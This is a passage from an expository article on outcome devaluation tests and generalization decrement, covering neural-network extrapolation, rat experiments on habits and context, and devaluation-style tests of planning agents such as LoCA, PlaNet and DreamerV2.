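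An earlier experiment did examine policies learned from reward. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained agents on four levels of CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. They then measured the policy's entropy in those levels and in new ones. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so it should be higher in the new levels if the action probabilities drift towards a broad average.

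For eight agents that had reached the maximum score, entropy did not reliably separate new situations from familiar ones. The chance that a random new situation had higher entropy than a random familiar one ranged from 52% to 76%, where 50% means no difference. For copies saved after the first training update, the chance was generally higher, at 71% to 78%, so much of the difference may have had nothing to do with what the agents learned about playing well. The new levels also came from the same generator as the old ones, which makes this a weak test of drift under large changes.

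Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to drift. When they blurred the images given to a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions drifted toward the constant as expected. When they added scattered specks instead, the predicted ages rose and moved away from the constant. They suggest that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. Something similar could happen in a maze if a new wall pattern shared features with keys.

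The fallback can also depend on a small part of the training data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that language models' wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the answers paired with unfamiliar examples during finetuning. If this carries over to game-playing agents, a devaluation phase in an unfamiliar room might influence what an agent does in any unfamiliar room, including the test maze.

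### Confidence that grows with distance

A different line of work predicts that outputs can become more extreme. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The function that such a network computes is a patchwork of linear pieces, and the outermost pieces extend for ever. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, considered what happens when someone multiplies an input x by an ever larger number α. Eventually the input stays within one linear piece, where the score for class k is:

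z_k = α(v_k · x) + a_k

The vector v_k and the number a_k are fixed within that piece. As α grows, the score of the class with the largest v_k · x exceeds the other scores by a growing margin, so its softmax probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the slopes.

Hein and colleagues confirmed this on four image classifiers by scaling up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was between 1.5 and 28. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the range valid for real images, which is where the theorem applies. When the researchers moved the values back into range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

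Less extreme inputs gave results closer to those of Kang and colleagues. A network trained on handwritten digits averaged 99% confidence on new digits, 82% on letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 46% on noise. Its confidence fell on all the unfamiliar images but stayed far above 10%, the level it would have if it gave all ten digits equal probability. For an agent, a partial fall like this would mean a smaller generalization decrement than full drift implies.

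The linear case could arise in a devaluation test if an input grows beyond its usual range in training. Suppose the policy receives the number of keys the agent holds, which rarely exceeded three in training but climbs to twelve in the test because the chests stay shut. If the score for fetching another key is 0.5 plus 0.3 for each key held, the probability of fetching one rises from 0.80 at three keys to 0.98 at twelve. If each key held instead lowers the score by 0.3, the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.04. The slope at the edge of the training data determines whether the probability rises or falls, and the sign of that slope may have had little effect on the agent's performance in training.

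Layer normalization, an operation that rescales the activity within a layer to a standard size, changes this behaviour. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that the outputs of an infinitely wide network without it can grow without limit far from the data, while a single such layer keeps them within a bound. In small experiments, networks without it continued the local trend in a straight line, while the outputs of networks with it soon levelled off.

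A bounded output can still be far from the training average. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks to square numbers between −3 and 3. One network used sigmoid units, whose outputs stay within fixed limits. That network's output levelled off near 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other. The squares in the training range average 3 and never exceed 9.

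Rocha and colleagues attribute the conflict between Hein's result and Kang's to the type of network. They expect outputs to drift towards a constant when inputs have many dimensions and when normalization or a softmax limits the output, and to grow without limit when a network predicts a number from few inputs with no such limit. This accounts for much of the evidence, but a softmax only keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. The scores that feed into it can still grow without limit, and the action with the highest score then gets a probability close to 1.

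Designers can also choose the direction in which a network's output shifts on unfamiliar inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU classifier and proves that this class gets the highest score as inputs move far from the training data. If a policy had an extra "do nothing" action that worked the same way, the agent would respond less in a sufficiently unfamiliar test, regardless of the outcome's value.

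### Overestimated actions

Agents that choose between actions by their estimated value have a further reason to respond more. Many of them learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. Its training target is the reward r plus the highest estimate for the next situation s′, multiplied by a discount factor γ just below 1:

y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

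Suppose three actions in the next situation are each worth 1, but the network estimates them at 0.6, 1.0 and 1.7. The learning target uses the highest estimate, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 it is 0.63 too high, and this error spreads to the estimates for earlier situations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the problem is worse for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. If an action never appears in the recordings, no reward ever corrects its estimate.

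*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measured this effect in simulated robots and similar control tasks. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible action, the recorded actions averaged between 0.62 and 0.84 across four datasets, while the actions with the highest estimated value averaged between 0.95 and 0.99. Layer normalization barely changed this. It bounds the estimates, but an unfamiliar action can still have the highest one.

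Actions chosen for their high estimated value often perform poorly. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of adjusting actions to raise their estimated value. The method with the highest estimates produced the actions furthest from the recorded ones, and its agent performed poorly.

These studies concern unfamiliar actions, but a devaluation test mostly puts familiar actions in an unfamiliar situation. The same kind of error is still plausible because the network estimates value from the situation and the action together. If grey walls happen to raise the estimate for fetching a key more than the estimates for other actions, the agent will fetch more keys. If the agent keeps learning in a devaluation room without keys, its estimate for picking one up can also drift without correction.

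### When a rise hides a loss of value

If the altered maze itself increases responding, it can hide a real devaluation effect. Suppose an agent goes for 70% of keys in training. In the altered maze it would go for 90% if chests still gave reward, but devaluation lowers this to 70%. In the equation from the previous section, the generalization term is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20 and the devaluation effect is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, so they cancel. An experimenter who compares only training and test sees no change and may conclude that the agent now pursues keys for their own sake, even though it responded to the loss of value.

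Existing theory can't supply the missing 90%. Kang and colleagues say they do not yet know when, or how far, outputs will drift towards the constant. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) ran into similar limits in *When to Trust a PFN*, a more recent attempt to predict the effects of unfamiliar inputs. They studied networks that use a table of labelled examples to predict the labels of new rows. They briefly retrained part of each network to contradict its earlier predictions on a new batch while staying accurate on known examples. These two aims should conflict less if the batch is unfamiliar, because the network's predictions are less certain.

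The conflict was weaker for unfamiliar data on nine of ten datasets. But the theorem that guarantees a difference covers only extreme changes, and none of the ten datasets met its condition. The strength of the conflict also depended on how much a change harmed the network's predictions rather than how large the change was. An experimenter therefore can't judge the likely decrement just by how different the test maze looks.

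Even networks that learn the same task can respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 networks to square numbers. All used a smooth relative of the ReLU, and they differed only in width and random starting weights. The outputs of 14 networks grew without limit on both sides of the training range, while the output of the other levelled off on one side. An experimenter should therefore measure how an altered test affects a particular agent on a copy of that agent, since another agent from the same training procedure may respond differently.

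## Experiments with animals

Psychologists can't make an exact copy of a rat, so they have measured generalization decrement by comparing different rats, or different actions of the same rat. Most of the controls for devaluation tests come from these experiments.

The idea of generalization decrement is older than outcome devaluation tests. Early in the twentieth century, the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov found that dogs trained to salivate at one tone also salivated at other tones, but less so the more those tones differed from the original. In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull described this decline mathematically. Learning theorists came to call the lost responding a generalization decrement, and used it to explain a puzzle about extinction.

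### Missing food as a change of stimulus

Animals give up sooner when food stops if every response had earned food than if only some had. This is odd if each reward strengthens the response. In 1949 the psychologist Virginia Sheffield argued that the after-effects of food, such as its taste, are part of the situation in which a rat learns. When the food stops, the situation therefore changes more for a rat that has never run without those after-effects than for one that found food on only half its runs. In her experiment, the two kinds of training gave different results when runs were 15 seconds apart, but not when they were 15 minutes apart and the after-effects had presumably faded. Later experiments found the difference even with a day between runs, so the rat's memory of its last run probably matters too.

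Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, point out that when an experimenter stops delivering food, the response no longer produces anything and the animal's surroundings no longer include food. Either change alone can reduce responding. Animals respond less if food keeps arriving whether or not they respond, and they respond less, at least for a while, if their surroundings change while the food continues.

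Dulaney and Bell (2008), in *Resistance to extinction, generalization decrement, and conditioned reinforcement*, trained pigeons to peck a key for access to a food hopper, then stopped the food for all of them. For one group the hopper and its light still operated, while for the other the hopper stayed still and dark. The first group kept pecking for longer. Neither group received food, so the difference must have come from the hopper stimuli. It might not be pure generalization decrement, though, because the hopper light had accompanied food throughout training and may have become rewarding in itself. Dulaney and Bell considered this possibility and measured how long the pigeons kept their heads in the hopper.

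Nevin and Grace's equation gives each effect of stopping the food its own term:

log(B_x / B_0) = −x(c + dr) / r^a

B_0 is the response rate during training, B_x is the rate after time x without food, and r is the number of rewards per hour in training. The constant c is the effect of breaking the link between response and food. The term dr is the generalization decrement, which grows with the number of missing rewards. Dividing by r^a makes richly rewarded responses harder to disrupt, much as a heavy object is harder to slow down.

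Nevin and Grace set c at 1 and fitted the other constants to data from an earlier experiment, which gave d = 0.001 and a = 0.35. Rats in devaluation experiments often train on a schedule that makes a pellet available every 30 seconds on average, or about 120 an hour. At that rate dr is 0.12, so generalization decrement accounts for 0.12/1.12, or about 11%, of the disruption. If every response earns food, the rate can reach 4,000 an hour, and the share rises to 80%. The equation also reproduces the puzzle about extinction, since it predicts that responding lasts longest after training at a moderate rate. The predicted fall per unit of time is 0.21 at 120 rewards an hour, 0.17 at 500 and 0.27 at 4,000.

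These numbers are only a rough guide. Nevin and Grace say their data were a poor test, because they estimated four constants from nine measurements that covered only two rates of reward. They add that d should shrink as the animal gets used to the missing food, and that responding often rises briefly at the start of extinction, which the equation doesn't allow. *To augment yet not contradict* (2001), a reply based on 45 early studies of reward size, calls the extra term too ad hoc. The equation is still used despite these problems, and *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* gives a later version for clinicians that keeps both c and dr.

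In a devaluation test, the food disappears for the devalued rats and the control rats alike, so comparing the two groups removes the effect of its disappearance. Comparing two actions of the same rat is riskier. With Nevin and Grace's constants, an action that earned 30 rewards an hour in training declines about one and a half times as fast, on a log scale, as one that earned 120. If the experimenter had devalued the outcome of the less rewarded action, this difference would look like a devaluation effect.

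### Controls for sickness and hunger

In the control for devaluation by illness, rats receive pellets and injections on separate days. *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference* (Steinfeld, 2019) describes a version that took twelve days. On injection days, rats in the Paired group received pellets and then lithium chloride, while rats in the Unpaired group spent the same time in the chamber without pellets before their injection. On the other days, only the Unpaired rats received pellets. As the Paired rats ate less, Steinfeld reduced the number of pellets for both groups so that they ate roughly the same amount overall. All rats also spent equal time in each of the two chambers.

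After the lever test, Steinfeld offered each rat ten free pellets in the test chamber to confirm that the Paired rats still refused them. Steinfeld then let the rats earn pellets again to confirm that pellets no longer kept the Paired rats pressing. If a rat presses in the extinction test but would eat the pellets, the devaluation may have failed, so the experimenter can't call its pressing a habit.

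Christopher Adams used the illness method in 1982 to compare different amounts of training. According to Steinfeld, rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing reduced their pressing after devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 did not. Both groups had the same extinction test, so the absence of pellets during the test can't explain why only one was sensitive to devaluation.

Nausea might also make rats dislike the chamber and so press less for anything. Amaya, Stott and Smith checked for this in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner* (2020), using a task where a lever slid into the chamber for ten seconds before each delivery of food. The rats didn't need to touch the lever to get the food, but many pressed it anyway, a behaviour called sign-tracking. All the rats received injections in the same places, but only half ate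 pellets beforehand. The rats that had eaten pellets reduced their pressing more, although the difference was modest in the extinction test. A dislike of the chamber from the injections alone could not have caused this difference, because both groups received them.

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla introduced a control within the same animal in 1985. They trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the foods with illness. In an extinction test with both available, the rats performed the action for the devalued food less than the other action. Sickness, an unfamiliar test or the absence of food should have reduced both actions, not just the one for the devalued food. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* calls a version with long training a classic, and notes that many such studies found no habits even after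 extensive practice.

The two actions could still differ in how easily a change disrupts them. Steinfeld describes an experiment by Sydney Trask and Mark Bouton (2014) that largely rules this out. In one chamber, action 1 earned food 1 and action 2 earned food 2. In a second chamber, the pairings were reversed. The experimenters then paired food 2 with illness in both chambers. In the extinction test, rats favoured action 1 in the first chamber and action 2 in the second. If chain-pulling were easier to disrupt than lever-pressing, rats should have favoured the lever in both chambers.

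Hunger is harder to control for than illness, because it changes both the value of food and the animal's internal state. A rat trained to press a lever while hungry and tested while well fed is in a different state from the one it was trained in, so it might press less even if it values the food as much as before. Bernard Balleine addressed this in 1992 by comparing groups that were equally hungry at the test. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and tested them in extinction when they were well fed. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten that food while well fed. In the reverse experiment, rats trained while well fed pressed more when hungry only if they had previously eaten the food while hungry.

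Generalization decrement can't explain why some rats pressed less while others kept pressing, because both groups took the same test in the same state. If anything, earlier experience of being well fed should have made the test less strange and the fall in pressing smaller. Balleine and Anthony Dickinson concluded that rats must learn what a food is worth in each state, and called this incentive learning. A rat can therefore keep pressing for food it doesn't need because it hasn't yet learned that the food is worth less to it when it is full.

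### Moving rats to another chamber

In a typical context experiment, the lever and food cup stay the same while the chamber's smell, floor and wall pattern change. Steinfeld describes one by Eric Thrailkill and Bouton (2015), who trained some rats briefly and others extensively to press a lever in one chamber. Half of each group then received pellets paired with illness, and the other half received the two separately. The experimenters tested every rat in extinction, both in its training chamber and in a second chamber where it had spent time but had never pressed a lever.

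All the rats pressed less in the second chamber. Among briefly trained rats, those with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the controls, and this gap was the same size in both chambers. Extensively trained rats showed no devaluation effect in either chamber.

The results from the extensively trained rats show how generalization decrement can mislead an experimenter. Those with an aversion to the pellets pressed less in the second chamber than in the first. An experimenter who had trained them in the first chamber and tested them only in the second might have concluded that they were pressing for the pellets. The control rats rule this out, because they still liked the pellets but pressed just as little in the second chamber.

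Devaluation did not completely stop the briefly trained rats from pressing, and Thrailkill and Bouton took the remaining presses to be habit. The new chamber reduced these presses but left the devaluation effect unchanged, so they concluded that habits depend on their surroundings more than goal-directed actions do. This inference relies on measuring the devaluation effect as a difference in presses. As a proportion of total presses, the same difference would be larger in the new chamber, where the total was lower. The inference also assumes that the pellets had lost all their value. Amaya and colleagues point out that leftover responding can instead mean that the rats still wanted the food a little.

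Steinfeld and Bouton later found stronger evidence that habits are tied to the place where they formed. In one experiment Bouton describes, rats pressed a lever for pellets in one chamber until pressing became a habit. The experimenters then devalued the pellets in three chambers by giving some rats an aversion to them, extinguished pressing in the second chamber, and tested the rats in the third. Pressing returned there, but the rats with an aversion pressed less than the controls. In a related experiment, rats returned to the original chamber after extinction elsewhere, and their pressing was still a habit. Bouton suggests that habit suppresses goal-directed control only in the place where the habit formed.

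These results are not fully consistent with the 2015 results, in which extensively trained rats showed no devaluation effect in the second chamber either. But they are another case in which moving rats to a new chamber made their pressing depend on the outcome's value.

A change just before the test can also make a habit sensitive to devaluation. Bouton reports this effect in rats with a pressing habit after an unexpected 30-minute meal of a different food in their home cage. Experimenters often feed animals an irrelevant food to control for satiety. This is meant to leave behaviour unchanged, but it may affect whether the behaviour is habitual or goal-directed.

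Steinfeld's first experiment also includes a case in which responding was so low that a devaluation effect disappeared. Rats learned to press in chamber A, had the pellets devalued, and then had three extinction sessions in chamber B. On the first day in B, Paired rats pressed clearly less than Unpaired rats. After the three sessions, pressing in B was rare and the two groups no longer differed reliably. Back in A, both groups pressed more and the difference was clear again. An experimenter who looked only at the final test in B might have mistaken a goal-directed action for a habit.

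In *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats*, a change of chamber removed the devaluation effect without lowering overall responding. Over two weeks, rats spent seven hours in a chamber with biscuits, crisps and jelly sweets, and seven hours in another with ordinary chow. In a third setting, they then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution. Before each test, they had free access to either the pellets or the sugar solution for an hour. They could then press both levers for five minutes, without reward.

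The devaluation effect vanished only in the junk-food setting. The rats had never pressed a lever in the chow setting either, so being away from the place of training can't by itself explain the result. In a second experiment, a sound previously paired with chow restored the devaluation effect in the junk-food setting. In a separate test, eating one food until full still reduced the rats' appetite for it there. The junk-food setting had therefore weakened the influence of the food's value on lever pressing, even though the value itself had changed as intended.

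### A devaluation that doesn't reach the lever

The same problem can arise when the devaluation takes place somewhere other than the test. Bouton, Allan and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of context on the instrumental reinforcer devaluation effect*, trained rats to press a lever for pellets and then paired the pellets with illness. The rats pressed less in the extinction test if the pairings had taken place in the lever chamber, but not if they had taken place in the home cage. Yet rats that had become sick in the home cage also avoided pellets offered in the lever chamber, so they had been pressing for food they would have refused.

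The researchers ran three more experiments to look for simpler explanations. In one, rats that had become sick in their home cages encountered the pellets again in the lever chamber before the test, but this didn't reduce their pressing. In another, rats became sick in a second chamber similar to the first. The researchers delivered the pellets in the same way in both chambers and controlled how long the rats spent in each, but the result was the same. The last tested whether eating pellets before becoming sick had made the rats dislike the lever chamber itself more. That could have reduced pressing even if the pellets' value played no part, but it did not fully account for the effect.

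Bouton and colleagues suggest that rats learn about the food together with the place where they earn it. A rat might then know that pellets are bad without applying this to the pellets it expects from the lever. Bouton and colleagues advise caution in calling an action a habit when the food was devalued in a different place. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) reproduced the result in a simulated learner that has no habits, in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*.

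Amaya and colleagues found a similar pattern in sign-tracking, but with a different cause. Ten rats became sick after eating pellets in the lever chamber, and ten became sick in plastic cages elsewhere. Both groups eventually refused nearly all the pellets in the place where they had become sick. In the extinction test, only the first group pressed the lever much less. When the experimenters then offered pellets in the lever chamber, the second group ate well over half of them. Their aversion had mostly failed to carry over to that chamber, so they had little reason to press less.

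Amaya and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Rats in the lever chamber needed six or seven pairings before they refused the pellets, while rats in the plastic cages needed only three, and the extra pairings might have produced a longer-lasting aversion. But in the team's other experiments, rats that had begun to refuse pellets in transport boxes ate more again when the pairings moved to the lever chamber, which also suggests that the aversion was partly tied to the place where they learned it. Location does not explain every difference between studies of sign-tracking, however. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* reports that sign-tracking rats became sensitive to satiety only after extended training.

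It is unclear why the aversion carried over to eating in one laboratory and not in the other. Familiarity with the two places may be part of the reason. In *Context switch effects and Context Experience in Rats’ Conditioned Taste Aversion*, a change of place weakened a taste aversion if both places were new when the rats became sick, but not if the rats already knew them. Rats know their home cage well, which would fit the results of Bouton and colleagues, but neither laboratory tested this explanation directly.

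The effect of devaluation by feeding can also come to depend on where the animal ate, but only after some time. Parkes, Marchand and colleagues (2016), in *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation*, trained rats to perform two actions for two foods, then gave them an hour of free access to one food in a separate cage. Up to two hours later, the rats ate less of that food and worked less for it. After five hours, they still ate less of it but worked for both foods about equally. When the rats instead ate the free food in the chamber where they had learned the actions, they still worked less for it after five hours.

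A consumption test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. If the animal eats the food, the devaluation failed, but even if it refuses the food, the lower value may not influence the action. Experimenters also have to check each individual. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed two studies in which most people had kept working for a food after eating it. The original researchers had taken this as evidence of habits after a single day of training. They found that these apparent habits depended on how well the satiety treatment had worked for each person. In both studies, people had liked the food less on average after eating it, but the treatment had failed for some of them.

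### From rats to networks

Applying these experiments to networks requires inference, but the consumption test has an obvious counterpart. Suppose a network has learned to collect keys and open chests, and the experimenter then devalues the chests. The agent should stop opening chests in the test maze, even when it already holds a key. If it keeps opening them, its continued key collecting does not show whether keys have become a goal. If it stops opening them but keeps collecting keys, the result is still ambiguous, as it was for Bouton and colleagues' rats, because training in a separate room may have taught the agent to avoid chests without changing how it responds to keys in a maze. The experimenter could repeat the devaluation in rooms that look like the test maze to see whether key collecting then falls.

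Balleine's design suggests a way to separate the effect of devaluation from that of an unfamiliar signal. If a red cross marks worthless chests, the experimenter can show it to both groups before and during the test, but teach only one group beforehand that marked chests give no reward. Any disturbance from the cross itself should then affect both groups.

Tests of a network may not need to withhold the outcome. A frozen agent with no memory can't learn from the chests during the test, so the chests can keep opening as they did in training, much as Dulaney and Bell's hopper kept operating without food. This avoids one source of generalization decrement. A frozen agent can also repeat the same test thousands of times without changing, whereas a rat changes with each extinction session.

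The sizes of the animal effects are unlikely to carry over to artificial agents. Nevin and Grace's constants describe animals that notice missing food, but a network that receives no reward signal can't detect a missing reward. There is also little reason to expect a network's habits, if it has any, to be more tied to their surroundings than its goal-directed actions are. Bouton explains this difference in rats by two kinds of learning that rely on separate brain circuits, and a single policy network may not be divided in this way. Rats also begin the experiment with an appetite for food and can learn from nausea, so an injection can change a pellet's value without any training on the lever. In a network, the same weights may determine how it responds to chests and to keys, so an update meant to devalue one can directly change its response to the other.

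## Experiments that lower a reward for artificial learners

Researchers have lowered a reward for artificial learners in several experiments. Some of these experiments copied the devaluation test used with rats, while others measured how well an agent replans when its world changes. An agent may then behave differently because of the lower reward, because of side effects of the training that lowered it, or both.

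### Planners that sort experience into contexts

The closest copy of the rat experiment is a simulation by Garrett and colleagues. They built agents that choose every action by planning, never by habit, and tested whether these agents could still press a lever for food that had made them ill, as Bouton and colleagues' rats had done.

On a training trial, the agent starts in front of a lever. Pressing it brings a pellet, and eating the pellet leads to a state called pleasure, which has a reward of 1. If the agent doesn't press or doesn't eat, the trial ends without a reward. Another state, illness, has a reward of −3. The agent is given the reward for each state but has to learn which actions lead to that state. Devaluation therefore changes which state eating a pellet leads to, while the reward for each state stays the same.

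After 30 training trials, the lever is absent for the next 30 trials. Agents in the paired group find a pellet on 15 of these trials and fall ill if they eat it, and nothing happens on the other 15. Agents in the unpaired group can eat harmless pellets on 15 trials and fall ill on the other 15, when no food is present.

The agent assumes that a hidden context governs each trial, and that each context has its own rules about what leads to what. To infer the context, it combines how common each context has been with how well that context fits the current trial:

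weight of context k = N_k × P(observations | k)

weight of a new context = α × P(observations | new)

N_k is the number of earlier trials the agent has assigned to context k, and α is 10⁻⁷, which makes the agent unlikely to infer a new context. The observations are three features of the chamber, three features of the lever, the state in which the trial begins and the result of each action. The agent then adds the results to its record for the inferred context and leaves its other records unchanged. When it plans, it relies mostly on the record for the context it currently infers.

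Suppose an agent pressed and ate on all 30 training trials, and now falls ill after eating a pellet in the same chamber. The three lever features were present on every earlier trial but are now missing. The model starts each count with one imaginary observation of each possibility, so the probability that a lever feature is missing is 1/32 in the old context and 1/2 in a new one. The three missing features therefore favour a new context by 16³, or 4,096 to 1. The familiar chamber favours the old context by about 7 to 1. Starting with a pellet favours a new context by 6 to 1, and so does falling ill after eating it. Together, these observations favour a new context by about 20,000 to 1. But the prior odds favour the old context by 30/10⁻⁷, or 300 million to 1, so the agent still favours the old context by about 15,000 to 1.

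If the illness happens in a different chamber, the three chamber features are also missing. The observations then favour a new context by about 600 million to 1, and the agent prefers one by about 2 to 1.

In the first case, the agent adds the illness to the same record as the good pellets. With 30 good pellets on record, about ten bad ones make eating look worse than refusing, so the agent no longer has a reason to press the lever. In the second case, the record from lever training doesn't change. When the agent encounters the lever again in its original chamber, it infers the old context and expects a good pellet.

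In the simulations, when the illness occurred in the lever chamber, paired agents pressed less than unpaired agents in the lever test (p < 0.001). When it occurred elsewhere, the two groups pressed about equally (p = 0.87). Yet when Garrett and colleagues offered pellets in the lever chamber without the lever, paired agents refused them in both conditions. That test begins with a pellet and no lever, so it resembles the illness trials more than lever training, and the agents mostly applied what they had learned from being ill.

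The agents also took longer to stop eating when they became ill in the lever chamber, because the bad pellets had to outweigh the good ones they had eaten there before. This could be why Amaya and colleagues' rats needed more pairings in the lever chamber than in plastic cages.

Longer training had a similar effect to changing the chamber. When Garrett and colleagues doubled lever training to 60 trials and kept everything in one chamber, paired and unpaired agents no longer differed reliably in the lever test (p = 0.16). The agents kept pressing the lever even though they had no habits. A longer record of good pellets makes a sudden illness more surprising. In the worked example, longer training lowers the odds against a new context on the first illness trial from about 15,000 to 1 to about 1,300 to 1. The simulation tracks 3,000 possible ways of grouping the trials, and a grouping that is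 unlikely at first can become the most likely one if it fits later trials well.

Paired and unpaired agents took the lever test under the same conditions, so differences in their pressing reflected the pellets' value rather than the test context. Paired agents pressed less than unpaired agents after illness in the lever chamber, which was therefore a devaluation effect. When paired agents kept pressing, what they had learned about the pellets during devaluation had not carried over to the test.

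Garrett and colleagues say that their account explains satiety experiments less easily, because being full should influence which context an animal infers, in a way that discourages pressing. They did not simulate this, but a full agent that inferred a new context would not yet know that the lever brings food there. It might therefore press less even if pellets were worth as much as before, which would be a generalization decrement.

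### Two exits and a one-way zone

Garrett and colleagues' agents had only six states to learn about. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that also works for deep networks. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The test adapts an idea from neuroscience. To study whether animals and people plan, researchers change part of a task and see how far the change affects their subjects' choices.

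The environment has two exits, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching either one ends the episode, and no other place gives a reward. Training has three phases:

| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training episodes start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | only in a zone around T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | anywhere |

The agent can enter the zone around T1 but can leave it only by ending the episode. In Phase 2, it therefore learns that T1 now gives a smaller reward without seeing the rest of the environment, much as a rat learns that pellets are bad without pressing the lever. A good planner should then head for T2 from almost everywhere outside the zone. In van Seijen and colleagues' small grid, a reward loses half its value for about every 23 steps of delay. T1 is therefore the better choice in Phase 1 unless T2 is more than about 23 steps closer, and T2 is the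 better choice in Phase 2 unless T1 is more than about 23 steps closer.

LoCA lowers a reward directly, whereas Garrett and colleagues changed where an action leads. An agent might handle one change better than the other. *Neuro-Nav* (Juliani, Barnett and colleagues, 2022) tested simple agents on both kinds of change. Agents that store which places they expect to visit adapted when the goal moved to a new place, but not when the layout of the environment changed. An agent with a full model of the environment adapted to both. The result of a devaluation test may therefore depend on how the experimenter lowers the outcome's value.

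Van Seijen and colleagues tested agents at intervals during Phase 3 and measured the share of episodes, f, in which they reached T2 within a time limit. They then added up the shortfalls:

regret = Σ (1 − f_i) × (training steps between tests)

An agent that heads for T2 from the first test has a regret of zero. On a task in which a weak car has to climb a hill, the best version of MuZero, a planning system, had a regret of about 2,200 steps, compared with about 7,300 for Sarsa, a method that learns the value of actions without modelling the environment. MuZero had therefore learned something useful before Phase 3, but it did not adapt immediately.

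In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) moved the main test to Phase 2. They argued that relearning in Phase 3 is a poor measure of planning because almost any learning method can improve once it has experienced the whole environment. They also measured the average reward instead of the share of visits to T2, and compared that average with the most an agent could earn.

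Test episodes can start outside the T1 zone, in places the agent knows from Phase 1, and learning is switched off during them. Nothing in the agent's view of the environment shows that T1 has lost value. LoCA therefore largely avoids the unfamiliar walls and altered surroundings that can cause a generalization decrement. But the agent has spent all of Phase 2 in one corner, which can also change its behaviour.

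### Fewer visits without a better choice

Wan and colleagues tested Sarsa and three simple planners in a small grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. The three planners did about equally well in Phase 1. After T1 lost value, only one of them learned to head for T2. Sarsa kept going to T1, where it now earned 1 instead of 4. The other two planners mostly moved back and forth without reaching T1 or T2, so they usually earned nothing.

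Invented results for 100 test episodes illustrate what happens if an experimenter counts only visits to T1:

| Agent | Reaches T1 | Reaches T2 | Reaches neither | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the agents, Phase 1 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 3.90 |
| Sarsa, Phase 2 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Planner that moves back and forth, Phase 2 | 8 | 2 | 90 | 0.12 |
| Planner that adapts, Phase 2 | 5 | 95 | 0 | 1.95 |

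Visits to T1 fall almost as far for the planner that moves back and forth as for the one that adapts, so an experimenter who saw only this column would call both sensitive to value. The visits to T2 show that only the adaptive planner has switched to the better exit. The average reward would also be misleading on its own, because Sarsa's falls by almost three quarters even though its behaviour has not changed.

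Wan and colleagues trace the problem to how the two planners update what they have learned. One planner revises the value of a place only when the agent is there. In Phase 2, it lowers the values inside the T1 zone, but places outside keep values based on the old reward of 4. Suppose a square just outside the zone still has a value of 3.5, while the square just inside has dropped to 0.9. The agent compares the values of the squares next to it, so it would turn away from the zone and then drift back towards it.

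The other planner predicts two steps ahead. Its predictions for places outside the zone come from Phase 1, when it usually headed for T1, so they are still based on a second step toward T1. The planner that succeeded predicts one step at a time and revises the values of randomly chosen places, including places it hasn't visited recently.

The lower reward probably caused the back-and-forth movement, since a copy trained in the same zone with T1 still worth 4 would have had little reason to turn back. The fall in visits to T1 would then be a devaluation effect by the definition used here, but it would not show that the planner had compared the two exits at their current values. A matched-context control can identify the cause of a fall in visits, but the experimenter also has to look at what the agent does instead of visiting.

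### Old data and forgotten rewards

Wan and colleagues then tested two deep-learning agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2. Both learn a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. PlaNet uses this model to search for a good sequence of actions, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on experience simulated by the model. Both agents controlled a jointed arm that could reach for one of two targets. Their only input was small colour images of the scene, and they earned reward for every step that the tip of the arm stayed on a target.

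These agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which they repeatedly draw examples. When T1 lost value, Wan and colleagues tried keeping everything from Phase 1, and separately tried clearing the buffer and refilling it with 50 episodes of random actions. Neither approach led to good performance in Phase 2.

With the old data kept, the agents overestimated the reward at T1. The buffer still contained visits that had paid 4, and nothing marked them as out of date. If a share s of the stored visits to T1 comes from before the change, the prediction with the smallest squared error is:

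4s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 3s

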